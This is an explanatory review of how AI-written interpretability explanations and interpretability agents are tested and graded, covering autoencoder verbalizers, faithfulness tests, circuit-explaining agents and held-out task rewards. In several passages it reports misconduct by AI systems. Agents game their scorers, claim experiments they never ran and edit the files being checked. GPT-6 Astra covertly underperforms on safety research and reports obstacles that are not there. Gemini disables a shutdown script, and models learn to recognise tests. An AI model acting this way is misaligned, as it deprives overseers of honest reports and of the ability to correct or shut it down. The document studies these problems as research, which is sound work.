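Under a proposed independence requirement, a check must be able to refute the explanation using something that the explainer's training could not have adapted to. In earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers thought it had used an intermediate feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, the answer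 would probably not have changed in that way.

The requirement is hardest to meet where people most want explanations. Anthropic found that the descriptions showed signs of Claude suspecting a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, these signs became less frequent or stayed as frequent as before. Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. It could be a belief about being tested, as the descriptions suggest, or a response to artificial-looking prompts.

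### A private code in ordinary English

A verbalizer could also get a perfect score without producing a single true explanation. Suppose an activation consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 9, and training produces a code in which ten animals stand for the possible values of the first number, ten cities for the second and ten kinds of weather for the third. The verbalizer then turns the activation (3, 8, 1) into "The model is imagining a fox in Lisbon in the rain," though the target model may be adding up an invoice. The reconstructor turns the fox back into 3, Lisbon into 8 and the rain into 1. With this code, it recovers all 1,000 possible activations exactly, for an FVE of 1.

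Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The fox code would also pass these tests, because the fox, the rain and Lisbon would still stand for 3, 8 and 1 after each change.

The Alignment Forum post reports an experiment that came fairly close to such a code. The researchers trained verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and in one version they told Claude to make its initial guesses false.

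| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before training on reconstruction | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers got almost the same score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Even with ordinary guesses, training on reconstruction made the descriptions less true. The code wasn't entirely arbitrary, because Claude's false guesses usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction seems to depend mostly on that part of a description. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar case, in which a few accurate words identify the activation and the rest can be false.

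Training did remove some nonsense. In another version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for Carthage to be destroyed, which disappeared within 100 training steps. Repeating the same sentence for every activation doesn't help tell them apart, but a false detail can if it varies with the activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The experiment may understate what the reconstructor can do, because Denamganaï had to treat the verbalizer's own text as the true description, and some of those texts probably already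 contained errors.

One remedy is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a language model that rewarded claims it could confirm from the text and penalised ones it could refute. This reduced false claims, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, so they now use it only briefly at the end. The check also covers only claims about the text, not claims about the reasoning of the model being explained.

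Their results show that the descriptions contain useful information. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. But with longer training, the descriptions became worse at revealing some things, such as when a book was written, while the reconstruction score kept improving.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

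Another way to test an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) applied this test to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. These explanations are ordinary written text and involve no access to activations.

In one task, a model reads a short profile of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then take another profile from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as age. Five other models predict what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The score is

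gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors they removed. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and found gains of 11 to 37%.

This test can refute an explanation. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a driverless car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicts that principle. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors in this way.

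A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. When the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, leaving about nine-tenths of it. The drop suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the gain came from information that a model could supply without access to the process it was explaining.

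In August, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to natural language autoencoders. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original method. The team collected puzzling behaviour from real conversations and looked for causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B reported a range of 2 to 9 for a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the number of responses with this error fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30.

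An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time when it saw only the conversation, and 80.8% of the time when it also saw the verbalizer's descriptions. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection well.

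Sparse autoencoders did no better, though some of these edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools had helped with planted motives because activity related to reward models stands out when a model is writing a recipe, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt. The auditing result may therefore be little evidence of how well the descriptions explain behaviour that nobody planted.

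### Training against the check

A developer can train a prover indefinitely to produce terms that Lean's kernel accepts. Unless the prover finds a bug like the one Kumar exploited, every accepted term will still be a proof, because the prover learns to satisfy the same rules that make a proof valid.

Reconstruction provides no such protection, because a true description and the fox code both satisfy it. Training favours whichever is easier for the two copies to learn, so a higher score after more training isn't a reason to believe the text more.

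Predictions are harder to game because the answers to the altered questions come from the model under study. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could use the gain as a training target. A model might then learn to list its likely answers without giving its reasons, which would be enough for someone who only wanted to predict its answers to similar questions. It might also change its answers to fit its explanations, since the same model produces both. The explanations could still be wrong on questions unlike those in training. To check, the researcher would have to keep some kinds of question out of training, whereas Lean's developers can publish the kernel's entire code and let any prover study it.

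## AI agents that do interpretability research, and how they are graded

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and chooses its next step from the results. It can run experiments on a network, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without running any. In March 2026 Tal Haklay of the Technion and seven colleagues described an agent that does interpretability research in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The agent's explanations of circuits often agreed with those of human experts, but the researchers devoted much of the paper to showing why this agreement is weak evidence.

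### An agent that explains circuits

The agent starts with a circuit that people have already found and has to work out what each component does. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives example sentences for the task, and studies one component at a time in a loop:

1. It reads the results of its last experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each.

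The agent can see which words an attention head attends to, calculate which output words a component makes more likely, and replace a component's activation with its activation on another sentence. It can also write new sentences. To test whether a head in the indirect-object circuit works only with people, it tried "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with the same role.

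The researchers compared the results with published accounts of six circuits.

| Task | Model | Components | Roles in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Naming the indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Choosing a larger number | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recalling objects' colours | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
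| Tracking what is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

Another language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and picked the published role that best matched it. The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. Some matches could occur by chance, since the third task had only two roles and a judge picking at random would be right half the time.

A simpler system scored about as well as the agent. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results for each component and asked for an explanation in one go. So either the agent gained little by designing its own experiments, or the grade didn't measure what it gained.

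### Why agreement with experts can mislead

The experts' accounts may be incomplete or wrong. According to the published account of Pythia-160M, one head attends to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. It may attend to the previous token more often in the original task's sentences, but the published description is doubtful, and a grader who relied on it would have marked the agent down for a reasonable observation.

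Comparing final answers also doesn't show how the agent reached them. The one-pass system couldn't test any of its guesses, but a lucky guess got the same grade as a well-tested conclusion.

The model may also have memorised the published answer. Without running an experiment, Claude could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit by number and give their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised them. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss because the model didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. For the task with boxes, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one without saying it knew the paper.

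To find out how far the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results on the indirect-object task:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the agent's score. Below 0.7, Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

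### Swapping attention heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Some of a head's weights determine where it attends, and others determine what it copies. The researchers swapped the two kinds separately and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed over 40 examples. They used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

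A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, the score is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit.

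| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than chance and usually worse than the experts, though results varied a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. Groupings with higher scores also tended to resemble the experts' groupings more closely, except on Pythia-160M, where score and resemblance were almost unrelated.

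The swap test checks how the agent groups heads, but not how it describes them. If the agent called every name mover head a punctuation detector, its score would stay the same. An agent that remembered the published groups would get the experts' score without doing any research. The test may also separate heads that belong together, because a head's weights, when moved to an earlier layer, may depend on information that the model hasn't computed yet. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

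### Networks with planted answers

Grading agents against a planted answer, a mechanism deliberately built into a test network, avoids relying on experts and makes memorised answers less likely. An early benchmark of this general kind, FIND (2023), graded descriptions of functions whose inner workings were hidden. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to circuits, using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One of these transformers calculates the running share of the letter x, the task Miller and colleagues used to show how ablation methods can disagree.

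The agent receives the circuit and a few inputs with their outputs. It gives each component one of five role tags, describes the component in words, and works out what the whole network computes. The researchers tried it with four language models.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
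| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Since 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models did much worse on them.

Even a reliable answer key doesn't show whether an agent examined the network properly. When Khan and colleagues removed the stage in which their agent tests its hypotheses, the share of tasks it identified fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a method. It identified about 77% of the tasks, as many as their own agent did with the same language model. But it intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples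 without loading the network.

Success on planted answers is also a poor guide to how well an agent will explain a trained network with nothing planted in it. Khan and colleagues had three of the models explain ten components that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a signal that accompanied the answer as a cause of it.

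This result covers one circuit, and the researchers had to write the reference answers themselves, but there is a plausible reason for the reversal. The planted circuits have about two components on average, and their training penalised contributions from anything outside the circuit. Llama's training had no such penalty, so its circuit contains redundant routes and heads that look important but make little difference when someone intervenes on them. A low score on planted answers is a good reason to distrust an agent, while a high score shows that it can recover a mechanism with a tidy description, which many mechanisms in trained networks may not have.

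### Looking for a feature in a trained model

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested agents on a trained model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It writes test passages, sees which features respond, and submits one. The grade is the average of three scores:

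- Rank: how strongly the feature responds to the concept relative to all the other features, compared with a feature that experts chose.
- Selectivity: how well the feature separates passages that express the concept from similar ones, such as an English passage about Portuguese.
- Steering: how much adding the feature's direction to the activations makes the model express the concept.

| | Best agent on each measure | Experts' feature |
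|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 by definition |
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

The agents were much better at finding features that accompany a concept than features that produce it. They also sometimes misread their own measurements. In one run, Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared a Portuguese sentence with its English translation, but then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, saw a strong response to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms and dismissed it as negligible. On another task, however, Claude Opus 5 noticed that a candidate feature for "cat" also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic", and rejected it.

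Part of each grade depends on what the researchers chose to reward. GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated Portuguese perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature did (88.8 against 85). Its overall score was only 64.2, compared with 95 for the experts, because many other features responded more strongly to the same passages. Someone who wanted to make the model write in Portuguese might reasonably prefer Sol's choice.

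### Agents that write for the scorer

An agent that can see its score while it works may learn to raise the score without improving its explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system in which one agent searches for features and another describes them. The describing agent writes 12 passages that should activate a feature and 12 that shouldn't, scores its description on seven measures, and revises it. For one feature, it corrected a label about troubleshooting technology to one about informal French.

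Across the same seven measures, a revised description ranked above the original overall for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are less impressive than they look because each original was compared with up to four revisions. If five unrelated descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. If the revisions were nearly identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. The agent had also used those measures to decide what to revise.

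In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with human experts and with Delphi, a standard program for labelling features. The main scores measured how well a language model could use a description of a feature to predict which sentences and words activate it. Over 27 features, Delphi averaged 83.8%, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%.

The experts' descriptions were often more detailed, which seemed to make the scorer less accurate. The description "The phrase 'so far'" got 97.5% on the sentence test, while an expert's description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" got 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were better, though by criteria they set themselves. In one run, the agent stopped investigating and reworded its description 45 times to gain 2%. It had a tool for testing a feature's effect on the output but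 rarely used it, because the findings didn't improve its score.

### Checking that the experiments took place

Agents also report experiments they haven't done. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago gave examples in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies, but their code contained none. One "validated" a circuit by checking whether a component was on its own list of components. *MechEvalAgent*, on the research group's blog, cichicago, attributes this to agents knowing the vocabulary of research but not what the procedures involve.

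Tan's group therefore built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to check the work of the first. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reads the plan and the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings hold in new settings. The group applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

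More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility. In one, an agent studying the indirect-object task found a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still reported that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis. Another agent calculated its main result from only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this. People made similar mistakes. One published project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

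Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code or could read only the report. It is uncertain whether all 51 extra problems are real, because the experts who rated the agent's judgments were three of the paper's authors.

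In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was examining so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tracked changes to the files. In his talk, Tan said that his group did not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

Such a check can confirm that the agent ran an ablation and got the number it reported, but is less able to confirm that the agent drew the right conclusion. Claude Opus 5, for example, measured the responses to Portuguese and English before it submitted the wrong feature.

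### Why it matters who wrote the explanation

Selective reporting can make a false explanation likely to pass a weak judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one false explanation in ten. An agent that privately tries 20 unrelated false explanations then has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one through.

An agent may also do less than it could. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Its main result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, was that on matched programming tasks the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist, and OpenAI's monitors mostly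 failed to detect this behavior.

*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the paired tasks had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation. Excluding the cases where the model openly refused narrowed the gap only from 6 to 5 percentage points, while excluding every case where its written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, the gap grew from almost nothing, but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

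These tasks weren't specifically about interpretability, but the same behaviour would be hard to detect in interpretability research. If a prover stops trying, it produces no complete proof, and Lean doesn't accept the theorem. But an agent searching a network for dangerous mechanisms can stop trying and still report that it found none, and a judge who sees only the report can't tell whether there were any to find. Later models may not make this behaviour easier to detect. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

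Authorship also matters when the judge is a language model, because the model may favor its own output. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference would be a poor judge of whether its own explanation of a network should replace an expert's.

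Khan and colleagues tried to limit such bias by using two judges from different companies and keeping the lower score. On a small sample, the grades agreed well with human raters' grades. But judges from different companies can still share a weakness with the agent they grade. For example, GPT-5 and Claude had both memorized the indirect-object circuit.

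## Grading methods by unseen tasks instead of checking explanations

Most of these judges graded explanations one at a time, and agents found ways to get high grades from them. A proposal posted on the Alignment Forum in 2025 would instead have one AI agent invent methods for interpreting a model, and reward it according to how much those methods helped a second agent with tasks the first had never seen. The second agent's answers are easy to mark, so nobody would have to decide whether an explanation was true.

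*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Lean's kernel evaluates only the finished proof, while the 2025 proposal evaluates the process. Under that proposal, people would believe a method's findings about a model because the method has a good record.

### A reward for saving work

The procedure has four steps:

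1. The AI researcher develops an interpretability method on a set of practice tasks.
2. The method runs once on the target model and stores what it finds. This resembles training a sparse autoencoder, and its cost doesn't count against any particular task.
3. The second agent attempts each held-out task twice, once with the method and its stored findings and once without them.
4. The researcher's reward is calculated from the difference:

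R = average over held-out tasks t of Rₜ(P₁ − P₀, C₀ − C₁)

P is how well the second agent did and C is how much computation it used, with the method (1) and without it (0). Each task has its own scoring rule, Rₜ, which gives credit for better answers and for computation saved. Saved computation counts because the second agent could eventually solve many of the tasks by running the model over and over. If it gets 80% of the answers right either way, but needs 1,000 runs of the model without the method and 50 with it, the method gets credit for saving 950 runs.

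Because the tasks are unseen, a method that suits only one task scores poorly. For example, a classifier trained to detect a single topic in the activations would be useless on most of the tasks. The author hopes this will push the researcher towards methods that find structure the model uses for many purposes.

A suitable task has to meet three conditions:

- Someone who could only observe the model's inputs and outputs would need a lot of computation to find the answer.
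- Checking an answer is cheap.
- Knowledge of the model's internals could, in principle, make the answer quicker to find.

A task that fails the first or third condition only slows the search, and one that fails the second can be discarded automatically. The author expects about 25 tasks to be enough, split into training, validation and final test sets.

In one of the suggested tasks, the agent receives a set of examples and has to predict which one would improve the model most if used for training. To find the true answer for 1,000 examples, somebody trains 1,000 copies of the model, each on a different example, and compares them. This takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once. After that, anyone can grade any method's prediction by looking up the result.

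The proposal doesn't allow a language model to mark the answers. A researcher that trained against such a judge might learn the judge's biases instead of how the network works, much as the agent that reworded its description 45 times was writing for its scorer. But the ban also excludes some of the tasks that matter most for safety. Searching for inputs that make a model behave badly requires something that can recognise bad behaviour, and on a large scale that would have to be another model. The author would develop methods on other tasks and then apply them to this one, but doesn't know how much optimisation against the judge would make the results unreliable.

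### What the winning methods might look like

If the search produced methods far better than those people have developed, they might still not resemble explanations. The author gives these probabilities for where progress would stall, for at least a year, after the first successes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full decompilation, in which the network becomes a readable program whose parts match human concepts | 5% |
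| Circuits, features or similar structures that account for much of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of separate tools for separate tasks, with no common level of description | 25% |
| Methods that ignore the network's internals and beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Decompilation usually means turning the code a machine runs back into code a programmer can read. Only the first outcome would come close to solving the problem of making AI behave as intended. In the second, the explained version of the network might perform like a network with about a tenth of the original's computing power.

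The third and fourth outcomes together are as likely as the first two, at 40%. In both, the AI researcher would earn high rewards while people learned little about how the network works. The author thinks adding a simplicity term to the reward, perhaps based on ARC's surprise accounting, could prevent this. But developing such a measure may require a theoretical breakthrough, while the held-out tasks need only reward useful methods in practice.

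Even the second outcome might not help detect a model that schemes towards a distant goal. If the goal takes ten times as long to pursue as anything in the training tasks, a method may have done well on those tasks without needing to detect it. The author is fairly hopeful, however, about telling deliberate underperformance from honest failure, because tasks about getting the best out of a model probably involve the same structures. A method that could do this would have been useful when GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research.

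The proposal requires AI systems that can do a month of well-defined research about as well as scientists at a leading laboratory. The author used the growth in the length of tasks AI could complete to estimate, with 66% confidence, that interpretability research would be automated between 2027 and 2030.

### Understanding or usefulness

The 2025 proposal measures usefulness, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether that is the right thing to measure. Google DeepMind's team came to favour it after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which the team judged mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, say they learned much more from proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a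 goal nobody can yet test directly. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better than others on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of success comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple technique. Nanda and colleagues count the case as a success because the test became informative again, although nobody had explained how the model recognises tests.

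They also accept methods that don't look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. They warn against relying too much on any one proxy task. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every lie from a model that avoids writing such statements.

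Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models with unusually small circuits, defends the older aim of understanding networks completely. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging with print statements, which show a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing. He also argues that people who know why a safety technique works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

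Gao wants explanations to pass strict tests without any loss in the model's performance. One such test replaces the model's activations with activations simulated from the explanation, and another is causal scrubbing. He says every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them as the methods improve. He thinks this is healthy, and he has evidence of progress. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while the circuits in his sparse models explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, those models were trained to be readable, so their circuits are smaller partly because the models are easier to explain.

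One reader objected that a language model absorbs too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one question about the model would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that might change the answer, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. This is a strong argument against expecting anyone to understand a whole language model, but not against making the tests gradually stricter. The scores of zero are a more immediate problem for an automated researcher, which can't learn from a score that is the same for every method it tries.

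*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to understand a model. The training task would require knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do, and the assistant would have to communicate what it learns in a form people can read. The post builds on *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), in which one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and another predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. The assistant succeeds if it answers questions about the model correctly and keeps improving with more data and computation.

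The right answers come from the model's own behaviour, as they do in tests with altered questions, but the second network could still use the concepts differently from what their labels suggest to people. The post also proposes rewarding the assistant for answers that help a person understand the model, with another language model standing in for the person. The assistant might then learn to write answers that help only the stand-in. The 2025 proposal rules out AI judges because of a similar danger.

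Fazl Barez of Oxford makes a related objection, that an assistant trained to predict well may produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone notice a mistake. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez argues that the ground truth should be whether explanations let experts catch errors and whether changes based on them fix the problem. In one example, a doctor asks why an AI system has diagnosed iron deficiency, and the system replies that it relied on how common the condition is at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this assumption doesn't hold for the patient's group, and the system permanently changes the model's weights so that it won't repeat the mistake.

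Outcomes are a good test of a repair as long as somebody can tell whether the model has improved. In another example from the same research agenda, a model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis and suggests steering the model's answers to similar questions. But a cough and breathlessness after a long flight can also be signs of a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill. A doctor who preferred jet lag might be satisfied with the change even though it had made the model more dangerous. One would have to know what was really wrong with the patients to judge whether the change had worked.

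Lindsey's team at Anthropic has also turned to more practical work. According to Lindsey, the priorities it announced in December 2026 favour research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their output may miss more. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved on real systems, and investigators need to know why. By this standard, a success would be a monitor that catches a bad intention the model never expressed, or an investigation that finds the true cause of an incident.

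Lindsey relies less on fixed tasks than Nanda does. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds them useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while exploring. Leaving the tasks until the end seems to work well for an experienced team that can tell a promising lead from a dead end. An AI trained by reward to do research can't postpone grading this way, because it needs scores to learn from.

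### Ten thousand claims and an imperfect test

Grading a method doesn't remove the need to check what it produces. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 claims about a network, such as "this head copies names", and 1,000 are true. A test that accepts 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones would accept 800 true claims and 450 false ones, so 36% of the accepted claims would be false.

A 64% chance of being true may be good enough for a single accepted claim. But an explanation of a large network consists of many claims that depend on one another. If a conclusion requires ten accepted claims to be true, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are true is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%.

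A second test with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It accepts 80% of the remaining true claims, leaving 640, and 5% of the remaining false ones, leaving about 23. Now 97% of the accepted claims are true, and the chance that ten of them are all true rises to 71%.

The two tests may share a flaw, however, such as using the same example sentences or language models that make the same mistakes. Suppose 200 false claims pass both tests because of such a flaw, and each test also accepts 250 other false claims by chance. About 7 of those others will be accepted by both tests, so about 207 false claims will pass both.

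| Tests | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share that are true | Chance that ten all hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 800 | 450 | 64% | 1% |
| Two, independent | 640 | 23 | 97% | 71% |
| Two, with a shared flaw | 640 | 207 | 76% | 6% |
| Three, with the same flaw | 512 | 200 | 72% | 4% |

Adding a third test with the same flaw lowers the share of accepted claims that are true from 76% to 72%, because it rejects another fifth of the true claims but none of the 200 false ones. Passing more tests therefore doesn't always make a claim more likely to be true.

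The result also depends on what share of the tested claims were true. If the agents had been guessing wildly and only 1% were true, just 14% of the claims that passed one test would be true. If half were true, 94% of the claims that passed would be true, and ten accepted claims would all be true about 55% of the time. Held-out tasks could help most by selecting a method that makes mostly true claims, which would help nearly as much as adding a second independent test.

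None of this arithmetic matters in Lean, whose kernel accepts practically no false proofs however often a prover fails.

### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out tasks stop being a fair test if a researcher uses them too often. For an extreme example, suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an agent may submit answers as often as it likes but sees only its total score. It submits random answers 100 times. Whenever it scores below 50, it reverses all the answers in that submission, so every submission it keeps is at least half right. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 submissions.

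The kept submissions average only about 54 right answers, but the vote combines their small advantages and gets about 79. With 400 submissions, it gets about 94. The agent hasn't read any of the questions, and it would get about 50 right on 100 new ones. A research agent can do this unintentionally if it keeps every change that raises its score and drops the rest, because some of the changes it keeps will have worked only by luck.

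The 2025 proposal is particularly vulnerable to this because it has few tasks. If 25 tasks are divided into three groups, the held-out group may have only about eight. Suppose a useless method has an even chance of appearing to help on each of them. The chance that it appears to help on all eight is 1 in 256, but if 200 useless methods are tested, the chance that at least one does is about 54%. More questions per task would make each score more precise, but they wouldn't show whether a method works on other kinds of task.

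The AI researcher in the proposal learns from the held-out tasks without ever seeing them, because the reward on these tasks adjusts its weights and determines which method is the best so far. After many rounds, only the tasks reserved for final testing have not influenced the researcher or the choice of method. People can use those only a few times before they start to have the same influence.

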